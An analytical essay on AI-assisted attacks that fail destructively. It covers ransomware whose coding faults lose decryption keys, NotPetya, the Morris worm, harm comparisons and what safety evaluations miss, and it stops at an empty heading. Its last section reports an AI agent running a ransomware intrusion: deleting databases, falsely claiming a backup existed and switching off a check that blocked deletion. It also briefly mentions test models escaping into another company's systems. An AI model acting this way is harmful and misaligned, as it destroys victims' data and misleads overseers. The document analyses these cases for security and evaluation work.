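# When a botched AI-assisted attack does more harm than a competent one, and what safety evaluations miss

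## What counts as a botched attack, and what it is compared with

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm or crime. Fraudsters and malware writers now use AI models for parts of their work, and they often fail because the model invents facts, writes faulty code or loses track of a long task. Most of these failures protect the intended victim, but some attacks miss their purpose and still do damage, occasionally more than a competent attacker would have done.

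Ransomware gives a simple example. It is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim a decryptor, a tool that unlocks the files with a secret key. In December 2025 a group calling itself Sicarii began advertising ransomware for hire. Analysts at the security company Halcyon found that the program makes a new pair of keys each time it runs, encrypts with them, and then discards the private key needed to undo the encryption. Neither the victim nor the gang can then recover the files, as Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* explains. Halcyon judged with "moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI coding tools, and that the tools could have contributed to the mistake. Sicarii is therefore a clear example of how such a failure works, though AI may not have caused it.

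Now suppose that a model had written this program in a safety test, and that the grader marked it pass or fail. Working ransomware has to lock files and also unlock them for a victim who pays. This program cannot do the unlocking, so it fails and scores zero, exactly like a program that crashes on launch and touches nothing. (A laxer test, which checked only that the files were locked, would give it a pass and overlook the fault.)

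Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do tasks that would matter for serious harm, such as breaking into a network or planning work with a pathogen. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, argues that an impressive skill is not dangerous in itself, and that evaluators should ask how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. The guide describes the point at which the outcome becomes feasible for that actor as a gate, with a ladder of resources and expertise leading up to it. The six things it recommends measuring include what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and how speed, scale and reliability change, but not the damage from an attempt that stops short of the gate.

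An uplift study is an experiment that compares a model with existing tools. Uplift is how much more people can do with the model than without it, so researchers give one group the model, give another only ordinary resources such as the internet, and set both the same task. CSIS reports two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the number who succeed divided by the number who fail, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, the figure for the group with the model would be about 54%. The other study, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. As CSIS reports them, both results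 concern how many people completed the task.

### Errors, accidents and attacks meant to destroy

Botched misuse is misuse that wholly or partly fails to achieve the attacker's goal because the model or the person relying on it made an error. That person may have asked a chatbot for a piece of code or handed the whole intrusion to an AI agent, as in the JADEPUFFER attack. An attack that fails because the model refuses to help or the victim's defences stop it is not botched misuse, since a safeguard rather than an error caused the failure.

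The model's errors fall into two broad, overlapping types. A hallucination is a false statement or invented detail that a model presents as fact, such as a password that does not exist or a claim that a step has worked when it has not. A capability failure is a lack of skill or reliability, such as being unable to write the code correctly or losing track of earlier changes during a long job. Sicarii's discarded key would be a capability failure, if a model did write that code. Human error matters too, since a developer who had tried to restore a single locked file would have found the fault before any victim did.

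Honest users have accidents with the same causes as botched attacks. A coding agent asked to do a routine repair may delete a company's database through the same mistake an extortionist's agent would make, and the company may lose just as much. The difference is the user's intent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident with no malicious user, in which models in an internal security test got out of their test environment and into another company's systems. Accidents like these are useful evidence about how models fail, but they should not be counted as botched misuse.

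Botched attacks are harder to distinguish from deliberately destructive ones, because the damage can look the same. One example is NotPetya, which involved no AI. On 27 June 2017, this malware spread from a tampered update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It encrypted computers and displayed a ransom demand, but researchers soon noticed that paying was pointless. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reported that the identification code on the victim's screen was random data. In earlier, similar ransomware, that code had contained the information the attackers needed to work out the decryption key.

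Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, distinguished ransomware, which is meant to make money and can reverse its changes, from wipers, which are meant to do damage and destroy data beyond recovery. He compared the new program with the 2016 ransomware its makers had adapted. The older version kept what it needed to restore the parts of the disk it altered, but the new one permanently overwrote some parts. Suiche concluded that the ransom note was a lure for the media.

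His rule has two halves, though, and the code is direct evidence only about whether the damage could be reversed. A commenter on Kaspersky's post asked whether this might just be badly written ransomware. Grooten (2017), in *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain*, took that possibility seriously, pointing out that malware authors make mistakes, some of them very odd. He also reminded his colleagues that earlier that year several researchers had mistakenly confirmed that a set of leaked attack tools worked against fully updated Windows machines. They were so eager to prove it that they didn't notice their own machines lacked a recent update.

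This was fair two days into the incident. Most of the later evidence against the mistake theory comes from outside the encryption code. Minárik's *NotPetya* (2017) notes that the payment arrangements were crude compared with the rest of the operation and had brought in only about $10,000 by 4 July. In February 2018 the British Foreign Office attributed the attack to the Russian military and described its purpose as "principally to disrupt". MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019), an entry in a reference catalogue of attack software, states flatly that the attackers never meant the data to be recoverable. On that reading, the attackers set out to destroy the data and succeeded.

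According to Minárik, the attackers meant NotPetya to spread only through internal networks, probably to keep it on target, but the internal networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices reached around the world. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, but estimated losses worldwide exceeded $10 billion, and the Foreign Office lists Russian businesses among the victims. So the attackers may have intended the damage to each machine but botched the spread, or at least been reckless about it.

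The two halves of Suiche's rule do not go together in Sicarii, because the gang advertises for profit but the files are permanently lost. The same is true of VECT, another strain, which Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) calls a wiper "by accident". Sicarii is the less clear case, because Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) found that the program also installs a script that damages the startup files and wipes disks, apparently to put extra pressure on the victim. Some of the destruction is therefore intentional and has to be separated from the destruction caused by the key error. By mid-January 2026 the group had publicly named only one victim, which its operator dismissed as a test, so the actual harm may be small.

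### More harm than what?

"The failed attack did more harm" can mean three different things, depending on the comparison.

"More harm" can have three meanings. It can mean more harm than if there had been no attack, which is true of almost any failure that takes the victim a day to repair. It can mean more harm than the attacker intended. Or it can mean more harm than the competent counterfactual, the harm that the same attack would have done if carried out as the attacker intended. The last two can give different answers because a well-executed plan can have side effects that the attacker never wanted. For example, a gang might want only money from a hospital, but flawless ransomware would still close the operating theatres for days. If the gang's faulty version closes one theatre for an afternoon and then crashes, it does more harm than the gang intended but far less than the flawless version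 would have done.

Ransomware with a lost key shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Let D be the cost of the disruption, V the value of the files that the victim cannot restore from backups, and R the ransom. We assume, generously, that a decryptor bought from a competent gang restores everything.

| Victim | Loss if the ransomware works | Loss if the key is gone | Extra loss from the error |
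|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays | D + V | D + V | 0 |
| Pays, not knowing of the fault | D + R | D + R + V | V |
| Would have paid, but learns of the fault in time | D + R | D + V | V − R |

A victim who never pays is much worse off than with no attack but no worse off than with a competent one, so this case passes the first comparison and fails the third. Such victims are not unusual, since the standard advice, as Computer Weekly notes, is not to pay. The error hurts victims who would have paid to recover their files. If a warning reaches them before they pay, their extra loss shrinks to V − R because they keep the ransom. That loss is still positive whenever the files are worth more than the ransom, which is presumably why they would have paid. The table leaves out what a gang does with its income. An unpaid ransom finances no further attacks, which counts in favour of the broken version.

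A botched attack sometimes does a different kind of harm from a competent one, or harms someone else, rather than doing more harm. A clinic hit by a working extortion scheme loses money, but if the scheme is broken, the clinic may lose ten years of patient records. An extortionist whose model hallucinates the owner of a server may attack an unrelated company. One can try to price both outcomes and compare them, but a single total hides a change in victims, such as from the clinic to its patients.

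### Success, harmless failure and destructive failure

An attempt at misuse can end in one of three ways. In a success, the attacker achieves the goal. In a harmless failure, nobody but the attacker is worse off, as when malware does not run or a forged document fools no one. In a destructive failure, the attacker misses some or all of the goal but still damages the target or third parties. To count as destructive, a failure only has to do more harm than no attack would have. Failures that also do more harm than a competent version of the attack would have are presumably rarer. Estimating expected harm requires knowing how rare they are, because expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability.

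The line between a botched attack and a successful one is not always sharp. If Sicarii's customers collect a few ransoms before word gets round, they have succeeded in making money. But the ransom trade depends on victims believing that payment works, and Halcyon has said publicly that in Sicarii's case it does not.

Four features tend to make a failed attack destructive. The most obvious is irreversibility, because the victim permanently loses what was damaged, not just the time needed to restore it. The second is uncontrolled spread, where the attack keeps reaching new machines or people after the attacker wants it to stop. The third is hitting the wrong target, through a hallucinated address or a misread instruction. The fourth is danger to bystanders, who have no part in the attacker's plan and no way to negotiate.

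NotPetya was deliberately destructive, but it shows how an attack can endanger bystanders. It hit Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) reports that the hospitals lost computer systems for departments such as cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month. Heritage Valley and two companies together lost nearly $1 billion.

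### The Morris worm

The best-known attack to go wrong through its author's own error is much older than generative AI. In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's 1991 appeal ruling, *United States v. Morris*, he wanted to show how weak security on computer networks was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

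Many copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris had the program check whether a copy was already running and, if so, not install another. He then worried that system administrators would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time the check reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. He had also expected computers to be switched off every week or two, which would clear out the copies, but the worm reinfected machines far too quickly for that to keep the number down.

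Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who studied the decompiled program, describes the rule slightly differently. He writes that one worm in seven skipped the check and became "immortal", never again taking part in removing duplicates. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) calls this the likely main cause of the overload. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes a second fault. When the worm ran out of certain kinds of new target, faulty logic sent it back to infect another local machine on every pass, which could make the number of copies on a local network grow exponentially.

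Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 and soon saw that it was multiplying much faster than he had expected. He called a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had so clogged the network that the message arrived too late to help. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, put the infections at up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts cleared most sites within two days. The appeal court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. After this incident and another break-in later that month, the Pentagon's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

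If the court's account of Morris's aims is right, the worm did more harm than no attack would have, more than he intended, and more than a competent version, which hardly anyone would have noticed. Spafford was less sure about those aims. In 1988 he judged the program "benign in intent" because it contained nothing designed to damage files. In the later paper, written before the trial, he called the motive a mystery and noted that the program had no means of stopping its own spread.

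GAO found no permanent damage and added that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. A competent attacker with worse intentions would have done more harm than Morris did, but the third comparison keeps the attacker's aim the same and removes only the error, so GAO's finding does not contradict its conclusion. "Competent" here means without the error, whatever the attacker's skill. Morris was an experienced programmer, and his error was in a rule he had thought about and included as a precaution.

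At trial and on appeal he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the loss. The Second Circuit held that the statute required intent for the unauthorised access but not for the damage that followed. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

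## Ransomware that destroys the data it was meant to hold hostage

Morris made his error in a precaution. Several ransomware developers have made similar errors in the part of the program that should keep the damage reversible.

### How the files stay recoverable

Ransomware usually combines two kinds of encryption. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and restore files, and is fast enough for large ones. Public-key encryption is slower and uses a pair of keys, a public key that encrypts data and a matching private key that is needed to decrypt it.

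*Obscura Ransomware*, a post by the extortion-response company Coveware, describes how ransomware combines symmetric and public-key encryption. The program encrypts each file with a new symmetric key, encrypts that key with the gang's public key, and stores the result in a footer at the end of the file. The gang keeps the private key, so a victim who takes the program apart finds only the public key, which can't decrypt the file keys. A victim who pays gets a decryptor containing the private key, which it uses to recover the file key from each footer and restore the file. Some gangs also use a different key pair for each victim, so that one victim can't buy a decryptor and share it with the rest. MITRE's *Data Encrypted for Impact* records this practice for a ransomware family called Conti.

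Many ciphers need one more ingredient, a nonce, which is a number used only once. ChaCha20, the cipher in several of the programs below, turns a key k and a nonce n into a long stream of random-looking bits, S(k, n). It encrypts the original data P by flipping every bit that lines up with a 1 in the stream:

C = P ⊕ S(k, n)

Flipping the same bits again restores the original, so P = C ⊕ S(k, n). The nonce does not have to be secret, so ransomware can write it into the file, but the decryptor needs the exact value. A ChaCha20 nonce is usually 96 bits long, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 2.5 billion years, even for someone who already had the key.

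### How much of a file VECT destroys

VECT is a ransomware-for-hire service that appeared on a Russian-language crime forum in December 2025. Its makers supply the software, a negotiation platform and a website for publishing stolen data. Other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks.

VECT encrypts only parts of a large file to save time. Check Point Research examined the versions for Windows, Linux and ESXi (VMware's software for running many virtual computers on one machine) and found the same fault in all three. The program encrypts a file of up to 131,072 bytes (128 KB) whole and adds the nonce to the end. It divides a larger file into quarters and encrypts a chunk of up to 32,768 bytes at the start of each, with a new random nonce each time. But it puts every nonce in the same place in memory, so each new one overwrites the last and only the fourth reaches the disk. It neither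 saves the other three nor sends them to the gang, so nobody can decrypt those chunks.

Check Point Research concludes that "the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable by anyone". Its own damage table does not support this, because it lists everything outside the four encrypted chunks as unchanged. The program destroys at most three 32,768-byte chunks, or 98,304 bytes, whatever the file's size, so larger files lose a smaller share of their data.

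| Size of file (1 KB = 1,024 bytes) | Share destroyed |
|---|---|
| Just over 128 KB | 75% |
| 200 KB | 48% |
| 1 MB | 9.4% |
| 100 MB | 0.09% |
| 100 GB | 0.00009% |

Three quarters is the share of the *encrypted* bytes that nobody can decrypt, and it matches the share of the whole file only for files just above the threshold. RansomLook's *VECT 2.0 Ransomware*, an independent analysis of one Windows sample, makes the same mistake. It correctly finds that about 896 KB of a 1 MB file stays unencrypted, but still puts the loss for large files at roughly 75%. The damage can be even smaller on ESXi because that version skips any chunk that contains only zeros, as unused parts of a virtual disk often do.

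Losing a tiny share of a file's bytes can still do a lot of damage. One of the chunks VECT destroys is normally the beginning of the file, where many formats keep the information that software needs to open the rest. In a 100 MB database that stores its records in 8 KB pages, for example, VECT destroys 12 of the 12,800 pages. The database probably won't start, because the opening pages describe how everything else is organised, but a specialist could in principle extract most of the records from the remaining 12,788.

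A virtual machine's disk image is in a similar position. Its opening chunk usually contains the map of the disk's partitions, which recovery tools can often rebuild. The other two lost chunks might contain part of a document or only empty space. Compressed files are harder to recover, because damage in one place can make the data after it unreadable. Modern office documents are compressed and often fairly small, so VECT probably permanently destroys many of them.

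"Wiper" therefore fairly describes what VECT does to a 200 KB report, but it exaggerates the damage to a 500 GB server disk. A victim without expert help may not see the difference, since neither file opens. With the server disk, the victim loses the money and days spent on salvage, plus any data the salvage misses.

Other faults make the state of a victim's files harder to predict. Edri (2026), in *VECT: Ransomware That Can't Decrypt*, found that the Windows version renames each file before encrypting it, and may then fail to encrypt files between 32 KB and 128 KB because it allocates too little memory. Its parallel threads also share memory and can corrupt one another's files. A file with VECT's extension may therefore be intact, properly encrypted, or scrambled in a way no decryptor is designed to handle. The security firm JUMPSEC found that files in the 32–128 KB range were renamed and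 given a footer but kept their original contents, according to Wondrasek (2026), in *VECT: AI-Coded Ransomware Becomes Wiper*. Edri's employer, Morphisec, sells recovery software and says it can restore "eligible" files, which is consistent with some files remaining intact.

It is unclear how many victims VECT has had. In April 2026 the gang gave access to its ransomware to every member of BreachForums, a crime forum with about 300,000 registered users, according to Dataminr's *Industrialized Ransomware Deployment* (2026). At the end of April, Check Point Research found only two victims on VECT's leak site, where the gang names organisations it claims to have robbed. Dataminr had listed three on 17 April, one of them unconfirmed. Leak sites mostly exist to put pressure on victims who have not paid, so those who paid quickly don't appear. Even allowing for that, the known harm is small compared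 with what 300,000 potential affiliates could have done.

### Faults that a free sample hides

Gangs often decrypt a few files for nothing to prove that they can. VECT's ransom note offers this for up to four small files. Those are the files for which the program saves the right nonce, so the test can succeed, and a reassured victim may pay and then find that the large files are still damaged. The test could mislead the gang as well. (Some victims may never have got that far. JUMPSEC, as Wondrasek reports, found that the address for negotiations led to an error page.)

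Obscura, another ransomware family, has the same weakness at a larger file size. For files over 1 GB, it doesn't write the footer that should hold the encrypted copy of the file key, so the gang can't recover that key with its private key. Coveware notes that samples sent for testing almost never include large files, and that victims can't know which sizes to test.

Nitrogen, a third family, fails at a different point. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* describes its variation on the usual scheme step by step. The program makes a new key pair for each file and combines the file's private key with the gang's master public key to produce a shared secret, which serves as the file key. The footer stores only the file's public key, which the decryptor combines with the gang's master private key to get the same secret.

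A private key is a number, and the public key is a fixed point G on a curve, multiplied by that number. If the file's private key is f and the gang's is m, the ransomware computes f × (mG) and the decryptor computes m × (fG), which are equal. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from mG to m.

In Nitrogen's ESXi version, a programming error overwrites four bytes of the master public key with zeros before the program uses it. The altered key did not come from any private key that the gang generated, so nobody knows a private key that matches it. Every file the program encrypts on an ESXi server is lost, whatever its size, and the gang cannot decrypt even a sample.

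Sicarii should also fail that test because it discards its private key. Making new keys every time wouldn't prevent recovery if the gang kept the private ones.

A victim of Sicarii or Nitrogen who asks the attackers to decrypt a sample file before paying should discover the fault and keep the money. With VECT or Obscura, the test may succeed, and the victim may then pay and lose both the money and the files. A test could also mislead a Nitrogen victim if the file came from a Windows machine, since Coveware describes the bug only in the ESXi version.

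When victims pay and still can't recover their data, the usual cause is sloppy code, according to Coveware, and not, as many people assume, a gang that took the money and kept the key. Coveware lists incomplete writes, crashes during encryption, and programs that nobody tested on files of several gigabytes. Such faults survive because every attack runs the encryption code, but the recovery code runs only when somebody pays or asks for a sample decryption.

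### Did AI cause the faults?

The evidence is weak for Sicarii, weaker for VECT, and absent for Nitrogen and Obscura.

Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, but that judgement doesn't extend to whether those tools led to the discarded key. The developers could have used a model for the website or the ransom note and written the encryption by hand. Computer Weekly quotes the judgement but not the evidence behind it, so readers have little to go on except Halcyon's experience with this kind of software.

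The suspicion that AI wrote VECT's code rests mainly on a list of countries where the ransomware is set not to run. Russian-speaking gangs used to program their ransomware to stop on machines in member countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most of these gangs took Ukraine off the list, but VECT's Linux and ESXi versions still include it. Check Point Research suggests that either a model wrote the code, having learned from older text that treated Ukraine as a member, or the gang reused an old code base.

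Both theories explain the list about equally well. There is some evidence against old code, since the gang claims to have written everything from scratch and Dataminr describes the program as not derived from earlier gangs' leaked code. There is also some evidence for it, since Edri compared VECT with related builds, one of which carried the name DEVMAN 3.0, and JUMPSEC found that name inside VECT. Neither theory is about the nonces, so even if a model was proven to have produced the country list, a person could still have written the faulty encryption.

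The rest of the code is poor. The program offers three speed settings, but choosing one has no effect. It disguises some of its text twice, and the second pass undoes the first, leaving the text readable. On a computer with eight processors, it starts 48 parallel workers, which mostly interfere with each other. Both models and people write code like this when nobody reviews it. Check Point Research seems to be describing a person when it blames the excess workers on "developers who read about parallelism but skipped the part about profiling".

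Some press coverage stated the claim more strongly. Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* states that the researchers think the code was "likely vibe coded using AI", meaning a model wrote it with little human checking. The article later gives both theories. Wondrasek calls VECT "AI-Coded" in his title but says in the text that this is an unconfirmed hypothesis. Counting AI-caused failures from headlines would give too high a number.

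Nitrogen is a useful comparison because its origin is better known. Its developers started from leaked Conti code, and Coveware calls the overwritten key a clear mistake by the developer and doesn't mention AI. There is also no suggestion that AI caused Obscura's missing footer. The problem is much older than AI coding tools. The cybercrime site Krebs on Security (2016) warned that criminals sometimes released versions of ransomware with errors that made files unrecoverable even for victims who paid.

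These cases show that ransomware can lose keys without any AI involvement, so a lost key is poor evidence that a model wrote the program. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer used AI. If AI-assisted ransomware lost keys twice as often as other ransomware, finding the bug would raise that probability to about 67%. If both kinds lost keys equally often, it would stay at 50%. Nobody seems to have measured how often each kind loses keys, and doing so would be hard, partly because researchers are more likely to write up a spectacular fault than an ordinary program that works.

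AI can still contribute to these failures, even though they also happen without it. Nitrogen's developers adapted somebody else's program and evidently did not check that the result could restore a file. A developer who accepts a model's code without understanding it is in much the same position. AI makes it easier to end up in that position, and it can do so without introducing any bugs, by letting more people produce ransomware they cannot check.

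The model's contribution also depends on what the developer would have done without it. If he could not have written any ransomware, the model's help accounts for the whole attack, including the encryption that works, but if he would have copied leaked code and broken it himself, the model may have changed very little. In VECT's case, nobody outside the gang knows which is closer to the truth. AI involvement is clearer in the JADEPUFFER attack, in which an AI agent ran the intrusion, than in any of these families.

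### An error that gave the key away

Mistakes in ransomware can also help the victim. CyberVolk, a pro-Russian hacktivist group, launched a ransomware service called VolkLocker in August 2025. It uses one master key for all the files on a victim's system. SentinelOne's *CyberVolk Returns* found that the program saves that key, unencrypted, in a hidden file on the victim's disk and never deletes it. A victim who finds the key can restore the files without paying. SentinelOne thinks the developers probably used the hidden file for testing and left the feature in by accident.

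A victim who learns about the hidden key on the third day may be too late to use it, because VolkLocker also has a timer. When the timer runs out, after 48 hours by default, the program deliberately deletes the user's documents, desktop, downloads and pictures folders. Entering too many wrong keys has the same effect. The countdown in the ransom note is only for show, and a separate timer in the program triggers the deletion.

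For victims who act in time, though, VolkLocker does less harm than a competent version would. They still have a day or two of disruption, but they keep their files and their money. The error helps most those who would never have paid, because they would have lost their files to a competent version.

VECT contains errors of both kinds. RansomLook found that the sample it examined had one encryption key built in, used for every file and every victim of that build. Anyone who obtains the program can therefore decrypt the small files, and the fourth chunk of each large one, without paying. If other builds share this flaw, a victim who refuses to pay is slightly better off than with a competent version of VECT, which would have left the small files and all four chunks of each large file unreadable.

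Wondrasek quotes JUMPSEC as saying that "Vect's incompetence makes it more dangerous", because working ransomware at least offers a chance of recovery through payment. This is true only for victims who are ready to pay and have no usable backups.

### What payment would have bought

The earlier comparison of victims' losses assumed that a working decryptor restores everything. If it restores only a share p of the files' value V, the extra loss from a lost key falls from V to pV for a victim who pays without knowing the key is lost, and from V − R to pV − R for one who finds out before paying the ransom R.

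There is no reliable figure for p. Coveware says that a quick search turns up a dozen contradictory statistics, and that results vary so much between cases that broad averages are useless for urgent decisions. Large surveys give better information about what victims do. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Among those whose data was encrypted, 48% paid the ransom and 66% restored data from backups. At least 14% therefore did both, perhaps because their backups were incomplete or they doubted the decryptor. The median payment was $769,000.

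The table below uses that payment as R and assumes files worth $3 million that the victim cannot restore from backups. The $3 million figure and the shares are invented for illustration.

| Share a working decryptor restores (p) | Extra loss if the victim pays unaware | Extra loss if the victim finds out first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.00 million | $2.23 million |
| 80% | $2.40 million | $1.63 million |
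| 50% | $1.50 million | $0.73 million |
| 25% | $0.75 million | −$0.02 million |

The last row shows a victim who is slightly better off because the ransomware is broken. A working decryptor would have restored $750,000 worth of files for $769,000, more than they were worth. The less reliable ordinary ransomware is, the less extra harm a lost key does. Partial damage to files also lowers the figures, since the victim of a fault like VECT's may not lose all of V.

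The average extra loss also depends on how many victims would pay. With p at 50%, each victim who pays unaware loses an extra $1.5 million. If 48% of victims do so, as in Sophos's survey, the average across all victims is $720,000. If 23% do, it is $345,000. Coveware reported the 23% rate for the third quarter of 2025, a record low at the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware counts its own clients, including some who faced only the threat of publication, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The calculation also assumes that every victim has $3 million of irreplaceable files, which overstates the average for organisations with good backups.

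A gang with a broken decryptor can still extort money. Many gangs now steal data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, as VECT's ransom note does. RansomLook found nothing in its sample capable of sending data out, so the gang must either use a separate tool or be bluffing. Sophos observed in an older article that criminals will demand money even when the encryption fails.

Paying criminals not to leak stolen data is no more dependable. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that police who took down the LockBit gang in February 2024 found stolen data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records through a software company, Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept samples. Competently run extortion can fail to deliver what the victim paid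 for, so a fair comparison with botched extortion has to allow for that.

### Whether broken ransomware discourages payment

Krebs on Security pointed out in 2016 that if enough victims hear that paying does not work, fewer will pay and ransomware will become less profitable. A destructive failure could therefore hurt its own victims while protecting future ones. A gang that supplies a broken decryptor also damages the reputation of rivals whose decryptors work.

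Coveware reports that the share of its clients who paid a ransom fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, and that only 15% paid when the attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. It says victims have become more sensitive to what might go wrong after they pay, but it links this especially to gangs that focus on stealing data and does not mention lost keys. Better backups probably also contributed to the decline, since Sophos found that recovery from backups had risen by 12 percentage points in a year. VECT and Sicarii had few known victims, so they probably didn't change the overall rate much.

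Publicizing a fault in ransomware can stop victims from paying a ransom that won't recover their data, as Halcyon's warning about Sicarii may do. It can also help the gang, since Coveware warns that criminals read technical write-ups and fix the bugs described there. VECT's fault was present in every version Check Point Research knew of when it published its findings in April 2026.

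## Attacks run by an AI agent

The developers of VECT and Nitrogen made their mistakes before any attack began, and every victim of the same version got the same fault. An AI agent can make a new mistake in the middle of a break-in. An agent is a program that gives a model a goal and tools, runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results, and repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. The agent may write code it uses on only one victim, so a published warning about one attack may not help the next target.

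An agent can also correct its mistakes during an attack. When a command fails, the agent reads the error message and tries something else, often within a minute, whereas ordinary malware keeps failing in the same way until its developer releases a new version. But the agent chooses each step based on its own record of what it has done, and that record can be wrong. It may log a database as copied when it hasn't copied it, and then delete the original. A careful criminal would check the copy first, but much of an agent's appeal is that it can run without supervision.

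### The first JADEPUFFER campaign

In late June 2026, an intruder used a flaw that had been public for more than a year to get into a server running Langflow, a free tool for building applications around AI models. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) gave the intruder that name and described the attack as the first documented case of ransomware driven from start to finish by a language model. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company.

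The agent searched the Langflow server for passwords and access keys. It then attacked its real target, a separate database server, using an administrator's login whose origin Sysdig could not trace. That database server also ran Nacos, a program that stores the settings a company's other programs need to run and find one another.

The agent tried to create an administrator account for itself in Nacos, but its first login failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure it sent a correction that deleted the faulty account and created a new one, and eleven seconds after that the login worked.

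Next it encrypted all 1,342 records of Nacos settings and deleted the originals, along with the table of earlier versions. It generated a random key, displayed it once and, according to Clark, never stored or sent it. It left a ransom note in the database with a Bitcoin address and an email contact.

Then the agent began deleting whole databases, some of which held customer records, judging by their names. The agent wrote in a code comment that the data was "already backed up" to another server. That server's address appears nowhere else in the material Sysdig captured, and Clark found no evidence that anything had been copied there. When one deletion failed because another database depended on the data, the agent switched off the check that had blocked it and tried again.

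### Why the agent fixed some errors and not others

The agent fixed the errors that got in its way but not the two that made the damage permanent, which were encrypting data with a key that nobody kept and deleting a database without a backup. A failed login is obvious at once, but encryption and deletion still appear to work despite these mistakes, which cause no trouble until somebody tries to restore the data. Such faults persist in ordinary ransomware for the same reason, but so do the bugs that make it crash.

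Fast repair can therefore produce more destructive failures as well as more successes. In an invented example, 70% of attempts run into an error that stops them before they do damage, and 20% of the rest lose the key. Out of 100 attempts, 70 fail harmlessly, 24 succeed and 6 destroy the data. If the agent can repair nine in ten of the errors that stop it, only 7 attempts fail harmlessly, about 74 succeed and about 19 destroy the data. The agent still loses the key in 20% of the attempts that get past the errors, but about three times as many attempts get that far.

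Attackers' early mistakes also used to give defenders some time. Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, argues in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that a human attacker whose first attempt fails stops to reassess and perhaps asks a colleague. An agent, he says, tries again in under a minute.

### What Sysdig saw and what it inferred

Sysdig had more than 600 programs that the agent sent through the Langflow server, but not the attacker's instructions to the model. Clark reports nothing from the victim about downtime, backups or cost. In the published code, the figure of 1,342 records appears only in a revised ransom note, which the agent wrote two minutes after the first. The agent could easily have counted the records correctly, but it also claimed there was a backup, which probably never existed.

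The Langflow server may have been a decoy that researchers set up to attract and watch attackers. Clark never calls it one, but he mentions text planted for the intruder to read and a file captured inside a "jail" (a sealed-off environment). The attacker also got back in through the same flaw after Sysdig had published its findings, which would be surprising on a real company's server. Clark describes the database server, a separate machine, as a production system, meaning one in everyday use. The loss there was probably real, but its size is unknown.

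The key may also still exist. The agent evidently read the output of its programs, since that is how it noticed its errors, so the displayed key may have been saved in the record of the model's session. An operator who kept that record could look it up. The published code also had the database server do the encrypting, so the key had to be sent to the server as part of the command. MySQL, the database software, doesn't log every command by default, but an owner who had turned that logging on might find the key there. Recovering the key would not restore the deleted databases.

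The evidence that a model wrote and ran the code is fairly strong. The programs are full of comments explaining why each step is worthwhile, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The corrections were fast and fitted the particular fault, and the agent's response to the planted text made sense only if it had understood the text. This evidence doesn't show how much a person decided beforehand. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark explained that a human had set up the servers, chosen the victim and pointed the agent at it. The administrator's login had not come from the victim's systems during the attack, so somebody had presumably obtained it earlier. "Start to finish" therefore means from the break-in to the ransom note.

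Clark also told CyberScoop about a staging server "used for the stolen data", although his report found no sign that any data had reached it. Someone who read only the interview would assume that the attackers had a copy of the data.

Other specialists have been more cautious about the case. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) notes that everything known about it comes from one company's report, which no government agency or other independent authority has confirmed. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, objected that much of the coverage left out the person behind the agent. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him as saying that this person looks like an amateur who let a model encrypt a system without making sure it kept the keys.

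Walton is right that the operator shares the blame. An operator who had asked for the key to be saved, or tried the agent on a test database first, would probably have avoided the problem. But a model that can work out in half a minute why a login failed might also be expected to save a ransomware key without being told. The attack counts as botched misuse whether the failure is blamed on the operator or the model.

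### Who would have received the ransom?

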